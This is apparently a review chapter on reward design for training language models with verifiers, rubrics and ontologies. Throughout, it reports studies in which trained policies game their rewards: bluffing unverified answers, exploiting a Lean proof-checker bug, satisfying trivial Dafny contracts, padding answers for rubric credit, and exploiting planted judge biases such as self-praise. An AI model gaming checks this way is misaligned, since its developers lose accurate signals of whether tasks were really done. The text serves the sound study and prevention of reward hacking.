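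The strongest evidence comes from Helff and colleagues, who trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. The reward came from the ordinary check in one run and from the check after renaming in the other. In the run that used the ordinary check, both scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the score after renaming leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run that used renaming, the gap stayed near zero.

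These were single runs on one type of puzzle, but only the checker differed, so they show that training with an incomplete check can lead a model to list labels. Renaming closes that gap but not necessarily others. A policy could still describe each eastbound train by its full set of attributes, joined by "or". That rule would still be a list of individual trains, but it would survive renaming because the attributes keep their names. Catching it would require a limit on the length of the rule or a test on new trains.

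### Paying for a claim nobody checked

A reward can also have a gap because one answer earns it without evidence. Suppose a model must decide whether a function is correct. A test can confirm the answer "buggy" if the model gives an input on which the function fails, but ordinary tests can't confirm "correct", since the function might fail on some other input. A checker that rewards "correct" whenever its tests find no problem also rewards that answer on every buggy function that passes them. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, call this answer a bluff and investigate when training teaches models to give it.

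Their main experiments use Datalog, a simple logic language. In one example, p1 and p2 are true, and there are three rules:

- p3 follows from p1 and p2.
- p4 follows from p3.
- p5 follows from p6.

The question is whether p4 is derivable. It is, because p1 and p2 give p3, which gives p4. If the second rule required p6, p4 would not be derivable, since nothing gives p6. The model must answer "derivable" with a proof or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow, which under the changed rule is p1, p2 and p3. A program can check both the proof and the list. But to imitate the problem that occurs with code, the researchers deliberately gave a reward of b for "derivable" without a valid proof. They gave r for "underivable" with a correct list and nothing if the list was wrong.

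On an underivable problem, a bluff always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r only if the list is correct. If the list is correct with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average, so honest answers should persist when pr/b is greater than 1. One starting model got 77 percent of its lists right, so with b = 0.5, r would have to be greater than 0.65. The researchers tested this prediction in seven combinations of model and task, including code and school mathematics. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as honest answers on at most 20 percent of the relevant problems.

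Some runs just above the threshold still drifted toward bluffing for a while, because updates on problems where "derivable" is the right answer also made the model more likely to give that answer where it was wrong. This effect weakened once the model had settled on the right answer to the derivable problems.

Below the threshold, a policy could sometimes recover by getting better at the honest task. At a ratio of 0.95, four runs first moved toward bluffing and then returned to 68 to 85 percent honest answers, because the model's lists improved and p rose. In four control runs, "underivable" earned r at random, with the same average reward at the start. Better lists earned no extra reward in these runs, and all four collapsed.

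Rewarding the honest answer much more caused the opposite error. At a reward ratio of 3, two code models called only about half of the correct programs correct. In Datalog, a simple solution is to reward only valid proofs and lists. Runs with that reward stayed 90 to 99.5 percent honest. The same solution isn't available for code when the checker has only ordinary tests, because passing them doesn't prove that a program is correct.

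### What a proof checker certifies

Formal proof comes closest to a complete check. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the stated assumptions. But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is a correct translation of the original problem.

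*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. Its automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings across 13 released versions with about 10,000 statements. Some of these warnings are false alarms, and the same problem can appear in several versions. In 398 cases the checks proved a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or assumptions that contradict each other.

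Many warnings concern Lean's arithmetic. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The identity a − b + b = a therefore fails for a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side equals 3. Other statements omit a condition or part of the question. One earlier formalization had contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so a short proof by contradiction was enough.

Such errors can make problems either impossible or too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective statements that two provers had failed to prove, after which one prover solved three and the other solved two. By contrast, pass rates fell on a corrected version of ProofNet, a collection of university-level problems, because some of the original statements had been too weak. In training, an impossible statement never earns a reward and mostly wastes computation. A weakened statement is more dangerous because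 the agent earns a reward for proving the wrong theorem. Outside training, the AI system Aristotle has already proved a formal version of one of Paul Erdős's problems that was weaker than Erdős intended, and the mistake came to light only when Aristotle found a trivial proof.

The software around the kernel can also fail. Lean has a command, `apply?`, that searches for useful theorems while someone is writing a proof. If the command remains in the finished proof, the proof is incomplete, and Lean normally gives a warning. Before version 4.20.0, a bug could suppress that warning, so an incomplete proof appeared to pass although the kernel had not verified the theorem.

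At least three proofs by DeepSeek's prover relied on this bug, though DeepSeek did not report it as an exploit. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes training with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified. The evaluations used a version of Lean that had the bug. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", the paper reports that the 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 university competition problems that the 671-billion-parameter model had not, and attributes this to an unusual technique involving the sizes of finite sets.

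*LeanTree* (2025) points out that two of the published competition proofs contain `apply?` and are therefore incorrect, and suggests that the smaller model may have learned to exploit the command. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify the same two proofs and a third one from another collection. Learned exploitation is plausible, but three proofs don't show whether training made the command more common. The bug was easy to fix, and a checker can also reject any proof that contains the command.

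### Verified programs and weak contracts

Dafny is a programming language in which each function has a contract stating what the function may assume about its inputs and what must be true of its result. An automatic verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every allowed input, a far stronger check than running a few tests.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs. A program earned 1.0 if it compiled and Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the contract or switched off verification also earned 0. The average reward on new tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 in 430 steps.

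Tan then read the outputs for five of the test tasks at different stages of training and found that some had passed without the model solving the problem. One contract, for a problem about packing cowbells into boxes, required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's program returned 0. Another task asked for the area of a farm that remains after building roads. Its contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, and the prompt included the code of that function, so the model's program called it. Dafny correctly accepted both programs, because they satisfied their contracts.

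The partial credit of 0.1 created another incentive, because a program that merely compiles earns the highest reward in a group where none passes verification. Under the usual formula for advantages, one reward of 0.1 among seven zeros gives an advantage of +2.65, the same as one reward of 1.0 among seven zeros. On tasks the model can't yet solve, partial credit can therefore push it toward code that merely compiles as strongly as full credit pushes it toward verified code on other tasks. Tan observed that the model converged on short templates that compiled.

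Tan then used a language model to rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger collection and kept the 1,149 whose contracts seemed faithful, not too revealing and not trivial. On these, the average reward on new tasks peaked at 0.247 and later fell to 0.097. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the output format changed. A further version that let the model see Dafny's error messages and try again raised the share of verified programs from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

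### Are rule rewards hard to game?

A policy can game a reward based on a compiler or proof checker without tricking the checker. The cowbell program, for example, passed an accurate check of a worthless contract. Some researchers have nevertheless treated resistance to gaming as a general property of rules. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that presents verifiable rewards as effectively eliminating reward hacking, since a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. Lean's bug is an exception to that claim, though a smaller problem than policies that don't need to trick the checker.

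The claim holds best when an output that passes the check is almost all the designer wants, as with counterexamples. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model wrote a separate checking program for each theorem, and the policy had to produce an object that the program would accept as a counterexample. One of the researchers examined 101 accepted outputs by hand and confirmed 99. They found no sign of reward hacking. With this sample size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

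Matching a short answer to a key is similar, as long as only the answer matters. In that setting, a policy exploited a fine-tuned model checker but not the rules in otherwise similar runs, which directly supports DeepSeek's preference for rules. Gupta and Joshi consider the preference sound because false positives generally do more harm than false negatives. But rules reject many right answers, and they reject more as answers become more complex.

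The claim fails when a policy can pass the check without doing the task. The train puzzles and Tan's contracts both allowed this, and in each a simple strategy passed the check on many prompts. Leaky program tests are an intermediate case because they rewarded plenty of wrong code, but the bugs had no common pattern that the policy could learn.

Some of the checkers' apparent resistance may also be due to models too weak to exploit them. The mathematics runs and the runs with leaky tests all used fairly small models, and OLMo began to take shortcuts only after additional training. A checker that was not exploited in one run may therefore still be exploited in a longer run or by a stronger model.

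## Rubrics written by experts or models

Many tasks have no answer key, test suite or formal proof. Nobody can write a program that decides whether a reply to a worried parent is good, and good replies differ too much to match against one reference text. Developers therefore often have a judge grade such replies against a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reports that the makers of several large models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, use such criteria. Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize invalid steps in mathematical solutions with correct final answers.

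### From criteria to a reward

For a rubric with K criteria and weights w₁ to w_K, the usual reward is the normalized weighted sum, where g_k is 1 if the judge marks criterion k as met and 0 if not:

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_K g_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria a prompt has. A rubric can also penalize bad content. Gunjal and colleagues phrase such criteria positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so an output earns the weight by omitting the bad content. Mahmoud and colleagues use negative weights instead, but their formula gives the same result.

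Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. A short answer tells the parent to take the baby to a hospital now, because a fever at this age can mean a serious infection. A long answer gives the same advice and reason, covers three more topics, and wrongly adds that aspirin is a safe way to bring the fever down. Aspirin can cause a rare illness in children that damages the brain and liver.

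| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care immediately | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains that fever at this age can mean a serious infection | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Names warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains how to measure a baby's temperature | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises the parent to keep feeding the baby | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
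| Reward | | 1.7 / 3.0 = 0.57 | 3.0 / 3.0 = 1.00 |

The long answer gets full marks because no criterion mentions aspirin. Even if the rubric's author had foreseen this mistake and added a sixth criterion, "does not recommend aspirin", with a weight of 0.9, the long answer would score 3.0 / 3.9 = 0.77 and the short one 2.6 / 3.9 = 0.67. Under the original rubric, the long answer would also win without its advice to get medical care, scoring 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67, because the three extra topics together weigh more than the most important criterion.

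### Gains over a single overall score

The simplest alternative is to ask the judge for one overall score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They tested the model on 1,000 other prompts from the collection.

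| What the judge received during training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the output | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the three rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked somewhat better than the weighted sum, although the weighted sum makes it easier to see where a reward came from. Rubrics also helped judges of every size prefer the answer that physicians had approved, and helped small judges most.

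These scores may overstate the benefit. The researchers used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge in training and in evaluation, so a policy that had learned to get high scores from that judge would do well in both. Multiple-choice tests don't have this problem, and gains on them show that rubrics can teach models more than how to score well with a judge. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best rubric-trained model did up to 7 percent better in relative terms than the one trained on a single overall score. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on science rubrics raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same test from 42.9 to 49.8 percent.

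### Writing rubrics as knowledge acquisition

Writing rubrics runs into the knowledge acquisition bottleneck on a larger scale than building expert systems did. A lung specialist supplied PUFF with 55 rules that covered every patient, but most rubrics cover only one prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried one general list for all prompts, with criteria such as "response is concise", but it did worse because it missed each prompt's specific requirements.

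Expert-written rubrics can take a lot of work. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries developed HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. Even so, the benchmark has little coverage of rare diseases, which make up 57 of the 674 diseases named in the conversations and less than 5 percent of all mentions. Most of the conversations are also synthetic, so they may lack the odd phrasing and unexpected concerns of real patients.

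Gunjal and colleagues had models write rubrics because human annotation is costly, though they give no cost figure. They gave GPT-4o about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and asked for 7 to 20 criteria per question, each with a label such as "essential" or "optional" that determined its weight. GPT-4o wrote about 155,000 criteria, three times as many as in HealthBench. They had OpenAI's o3-mini do the same for science questions.

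A reference answer doesn't always provide much guidance. One of their science questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" could affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence saying that ethanol is the better solvent. The model still wrote seven criteria, and the reference answer supports only one of them. Another criterion rewards an explanation of how "immulcifiers" work, although the word is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

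Later methods give the model more information. Shan and Shao describe methods that derive criteria by comparing answers and others that rewrite the rubric as the policy changes. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a rubric-writing model trained on experts' choices between pairs of research reports. The report the experts preferred scored higher under the model's rubrics 65.7 percent of the time.

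Model-written rubrics still tend to omit a request's unstated requirements. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, give the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse answer often looked better, for example because it was longer or better formatted. Models picked the better answer 27 percentage points more often with a human-written rubric than with one they had written themselves.

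In the training results above, rubrics by models did about as well as those by physicians, but those models had reference answers. The models in RubricBench saw only the request, which may explain why their rubrics did worse. Without reference answers, model-written rubrics did slightly worse than the physicians' rubrics in training too. RubricBench also contains only pairs that are hard to judge, so its gap is probably larger than it would be for typical answers.

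Criteria that penalize mistakes are especially hard to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all such criteria from their model-written rubrics, the test score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suggest that the criteria were too vague to matter, since writing useful ones requires anticipating how a model will fail. People who built expert systems had the same difficulty.

### Disagreement among experts

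Experts often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a reply and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, so differences in strictness were not the main reason. The criterion explained 15.8 percent, and the other 82 percent depended on the particular case or on chance.

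Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed on borderline ones. Missing information, such as relevant details about the patient, more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but the lack of a settled medical answer did not increase the odds. Better prompts might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, although missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

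Other studies also found imperfect agreement. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of Chinese physicians who applied the same rubrics agreed substantially but unevenly, often differing over plausible replies that left details such as emergency thresholds implicit. In the study of learned rubrics, the experts who compared research reports agreed on 71.4 percent of pairs, which limits how well any rubric writer trained on their choices can do.

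These figures all concern grading or ranking answers. Much less is known about how often two experts who agree on every verdict would still write different rubrics for the same question. The usual procedures for writing rubrics also hide such differences. For RubricBench, two annotators drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts and kept only the criteria on which the annotators agreed. This removes idiosyncratic criteria, but it can also remove a valid one that only one annotator thought of.

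### When the judge misapplies a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues designed experiments to separate the judge's errors from omissions in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from a large automatically generated collection. For each field, they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A medical run requires about a million gradings, so developers often choose a cheap judge.

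A reference panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded outputs for evaluation only. On the starting model's outputs, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with the majority on 92 percent of criteria in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected. For example, if the judge newly credited ten criteria of equal weight and all three members rejected four of them, the share was 40 percent.

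| Field | Judge in training | Share of new credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. Larger policies had the same problem. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39 percent in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

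The share of rejected credits can rise simply because real improvements run out and errors make up more of what is new. HealthBench scores are separate evidence that the policy got worse. Under the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 31.9 percent at step 350 and stayed near that level.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort all 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36 percent, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement, such as one warning sign where the criterion required three. In 35 percent, it credited something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29 percent, it matched too loosely, for example by accepting a related concept or any mention of the topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same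 for both judges and barely changed during training.

The panel also makes mistakes. The researchers compared the models with human experts on about 3,200 criteria per field, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel is therefore a reasonable standard for the weak judge. But the strong judge matched the experts as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs were probably correct.

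### A warning sign from the policy itself

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also proposed a diagnostic that needs only the policy and the rubrics, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then measure how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

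Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt, rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer has an ℓ of −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, its gap is −0.4. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. In the medical runs with the weak judge, however, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have lowered the panel's score by less than 2 points out of 100.

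The same measurements showed that the policy had learned little of the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 out of 1 when its instructions included the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without it. The gap also doesn't reveal problems that the rubric omits, because it compares the policy only with answers written to satisfy that rubric.

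### When the rubric lacks a criterion

To study omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final model from the medical run under the strong judge with the model before training. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without them, the same three panel models preferred the untrained one on 78.4 percent. They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7:

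| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A more accurate judge couldn't have prevented this, since the panel itself preferred the trained model when it applied the rubrics. But using a better judge reduced the decline in overall quality, which was about twice as large under the weak judge.

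The panel had no rubrics in this comparison, but its instructions still named the five specific qualities in the table. It also had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The trained model did worse by that standard, but physicians or patients might weigh completeness against length differently.

The researchers trace the reversal to what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6 percent went to avoiding errors or other unwanted content. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way the answer could be false, bloated or irrelevant.

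Training improved what the rubrics mostly rewarded. The weighted share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, increased the most, from 26 to 60 percent. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The answers also contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and include more errors, but the proportion of their claims that were false hardly differed. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding criteria against errors would have prevented the decline. HealthBench scores can't show whether the trained model's answers are better overall, because presence criteria also make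 up 76 percent of the benchmark's weight.

### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and evaluated it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score on the criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the criteria physicians had agreed on, which test whether the reply makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

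The researchers found the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

They then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the verdicts became a reward:

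| Reward used in training | Score on the physicians' agreed criteria |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 |
| Credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them | 34.9 |
| One overall score after reading the whole rubric | 36.7 |

The weighted sum is clearly part of the problem, and length alone is not. But training on a single overall score, which involves no addition, still lowered the result by 17 points. Missing criteria could explain some of that remaining loss. Results under the weighted sum also varied by field, with a comparable score falling by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rising by 16.0 in creative and other writing.

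The study also shows how much a verdict can depend on which model gives it. Without seeing a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna each compared answers from before and after training. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answer from before training in 66 percent of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 94 percent. In science, the figures were 1 percent and 90 percent.

Other proposed remedies change the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the policy's errors.

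### Biases planted in a judge

A real judge has several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting and when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time in an environment called CHERRL. One judge graded each output against the rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the output contained a particular feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on the total, while the researchers tracked the rubric score separately.

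They tested four features on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the total had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Exploitation began, VerInstruct | Exploitation began, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
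| Phrases of blessing | Never | Step 68 |
| A particular output structure | Step 301 | Never |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The policy found six of the eight biases. Wang and colleagues think it missed the other two because blessings are rare in VerInstruct answers and the required structure is rare in medical answers. They think it might have found both with longer training.

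How soon the policy exploited a bias depended on whether the feature tended to accompany good answers. For the first 60 steps, the researchers calculated each feature's odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful outputs than in unsuccessful ones. On VerInstruct, the ratio was 1.09 for the words, 0.86 for the structure and 0.53 for self-praise, and the policy began exploiting them in that order. The ratios also matched the order of exploitation on HealthBench. Egashira and colleagues' trigger phrases followed a similar pattern.

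Self-praise was associated with failure, yet it eventually spread in both settings, which may be due to how the bonus works. A checker that only accepts or rejects gives no extra reward for a trigger once the answer is right. CHERRL adds the bonus to the rubric score, so including the feature raises the reward even when the answer is already good.

Once exploitation began, the frequency of most features rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The output structure spread more slowly, apparently because it was hard to produce. The untrained model produced it only 66 percent of the time when asked, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

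Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most harm. The model that learned it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training. The same model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4.

Wang and colleagues also built a monitoring agent that saw the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores but not the separate rubric scores. It detected exploitation in all six runs by comparing outputs from early and late in training, and it dated the start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined steps in isolation each missed exploitation in three of the six runs.

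## Ontologies and policy rules as the source of reward

People usually write a new rubric for each prompt. An ontology or a set of rules can cover thousands of prompts, and often someone already maintains it for another purpose. When it doesn't cover an output, the reward depends partly on how the checking software treats missing information.

### Open and closed worlds

An ontology consists mainly of classes, relations and axioms. Classes are kinds of things, such as patients, drugs and penicillins. Relations connect things, as "takes" connects a patient to a drug. Axioms are statements that must hold, for example, that every penicillin is a drug. Facts about individual things are written as triples, as in a knowledge graph.

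Many ontologies use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium. A program called a reasoner works out what follows from an ontology's axioms and facts, and finds contradictions. OWL has an open-world reading, in which anything that the ontology neither implies nor rules out is unknown. Most databases have a closed-world reading, in which anything missing is false, so a flight that isn't in an airline's database is assumed not to exist.

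The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), another standard of the same consortium, works more like a database. It tests whether the recorded data meet conditions called shapes. *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026), which describes a knowledge graph for biodiversity research, gives the example of a rule that every publication must have a DOI, a permanent identifier. If the DOI is missing, the SHACL validator reports a violation. An OWL reasoner with the axiom "every publication has a DOI" would report no problem, because it would infer that the DOI exists but nobody recorded it.

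### An output that passes because a fact is missing

Suppose a policy recommends antibiotics, and a program translates each recommendation into triples. The checker gives a reward of 1 if the reasoner finds no contradiction. Under one axiom, no one with a penicillin allergy takes a penicillin. The ontology lists ampicillin as a penicillin, but it lists amoxicillin only as a drug, because nobody recorded that it is also a penicillin.

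Maria is allergic to penicillins. If the policy recommends ampicillin, the reasoner finds a contradiction and the reward is 0. Amoxicillin is also a penicillin and could harm her just as badly, but if the policy recommends it, the reasoner cannot infer that the axiom applies, so it finds no contradiction and the reward is 1.

Switching to a closed-world check doesn't help if the rule stays the same. A SHACL shape with this prohibition looks for a record that amoxicillin is a penicillin, finds none and accepts the output. The result changes only if the rule demands positive evidence of safety:

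| Rule for patients with a penicillin allergy | OWL reasoner | SHACL validator |
|---|---|---|
| They take no penicillins | Accepts amoxicillin because nothing contradicts it | Accepts amoxicillin because no record lists it as a penicillin |
| They take only penicillin-free drugs | Accepts amoxicillin and concludes that it is penicillin-free | Rejects amoxicillin because no record lists it as penicillin-free |

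Under the second rule, the reasoner treats the axiom as true and infers a dangerous conclusion from it. The SHACL version rejects drugs by default, so it also rejects every safe drug that nobody has labeled.

If the reward measures only consistency with the ontology, a policy could also earn full reward by recommending nothing, because an output that makes no medical claims can't contradict the ontology.

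### Checks on finished agents

Some systems check a model's proposals against an ontology at run time but don't train the model on the verdicts. In *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), an agent repairs hidden faults in simulated factories using old maintenance records. A language model proposes explanations and actions, and a symbolic verifier marks each of their conditions as true, false or unknown. A false condition blocks an action, but a missing reading alone doesn't. If an action needs an explanation, current readings must also confirm every condition of that explanation before the action can go ahead.

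It repaired 79 to 90 percent of faults, depending on factory size, compared with 64 to 67 percent for the next best method. It also made 70 to 91 percent fewer futile repairs than that method. However, conditions can be too strict. In a survival game, a rival system called NeSyC learned conditions so restrictive that its agent kept waiting instead of acting.

SHACL has similar uses. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes a loop in which a validator lists violations, a language model repairs the graph, and the validator checks it again. In one case, the graph didn't name the dataset used to pretrain the AlchemBERT model, and the language model added it from the original sources. *PolicyKG* (2026) translates an institution's written policies into SHACL for compliance checks. A gap in any of these checks can let a bad result through, but it doesn't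 make the model more likely to produce another.

### Matching terms and facts in a graph

Rewards drawn from medical vocabularies and knowledge graphs mostly match terms and involve no logical reasoning. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, used the Unified Medical Language System, a large vocabulary that gives synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" the same identifier. Software extracts the set of identifiers from the output (G) and from a reference answer (A), and the reward is

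2 · |G ∩ A| / (|G| + |A|)

Suppose the reference answer contains two concepts, ceftriaxone and meningitis. An output with only these two scores 1, and one that adds six others scores 4 / (8 + 2) = 0.4, so padding lowers the score. But "avoid ceftriaxone in meningitis" also scores 1. Tanna and Jindal acknowledge that an output can name the right concepts in a nonsensical order and still score well.

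They therefore gave this overlap a weight of only 0.3. A penalty for padding and repetition, which the policy learned to exploit early in training without the penalty, had a weight of 0.1. The remaining 0.6 went to a language model that judged qualities such as safety and evidence on a scale from 0 to 5. According to the published formula, however, this part measures only how certain the judge is, so an answer it is certain deserves 0 gets the same full reward for this part as one it is certain deserves 5.

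With only the concept overlap and the penalty, a small model gave the exact answer to 59.2 percent of medical exam questions. The full combination reached 70.0 percent and ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers reached 68.0 percent, but the difference between these two was not statistically significant. Tanna and Jindal suggest that concept overlap is harder to game than a learned reward model, but they did not test this.

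Kansal and Jha use a path reward that counts how many terms from a chain of facts appear in the reasoning. Adding irrelevant terms doesn't lower the count. To discourage trivial matches, they added a bonus for mentioning at least two of the chain's terms and a penalty for repetition. The path reward can reach 1.5, while a right answer adds 0.1 and a wrong one subtracts 1. A wrong answer whose reasoning mentions the whole chain can therefore earn 0.5, more than the 0.1 for a right answer whose reasoning mentions none of it. With the same reasoning, a right answer still earns 1.1 more than a wrong one.

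Kansal and Jha found that this combination worked better than the other rewards they tried, including one for "thinking quality" that led to reward hacking. They drew the training questions, the rewards and the test questions from the same knowledge graph, so a test score can't show whether the graph is wrong or incomplete.

In *Knowledge-to-Verification*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use an answer-gated reward, which gives points for reasoning only when the answer is right. They had a language model extract a knowledge graph from texts about agriculture, law and medicine. They took chains of three linked entities from the graph and hid one entity in each to make a fill-in-the-blank question. A right answer gets 6 points, the correct format up to 0.75, and the reasoning up to 1, depending on how much of a checklist it satisfies. A right answer in the correct format, with reasoning that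 satisfies half the checklist, gets 7.25 points. A wrong answer gets at most 0.75, however good its reasoning.

The graph supplies only the question and its answer. A language model writes the checklist by adapting general criteria to them, so the checklist can have the same omissions as other model-written rubrics. The answer check also has a closed-world flaw, because it rejects correct answers that differ from the graph's. If the question is "____ infects rice, which grows in flooded fields" and the graph's answer is the rice blast fungus, a policy that names another pathogen that infects rice earns nothing for its answer.

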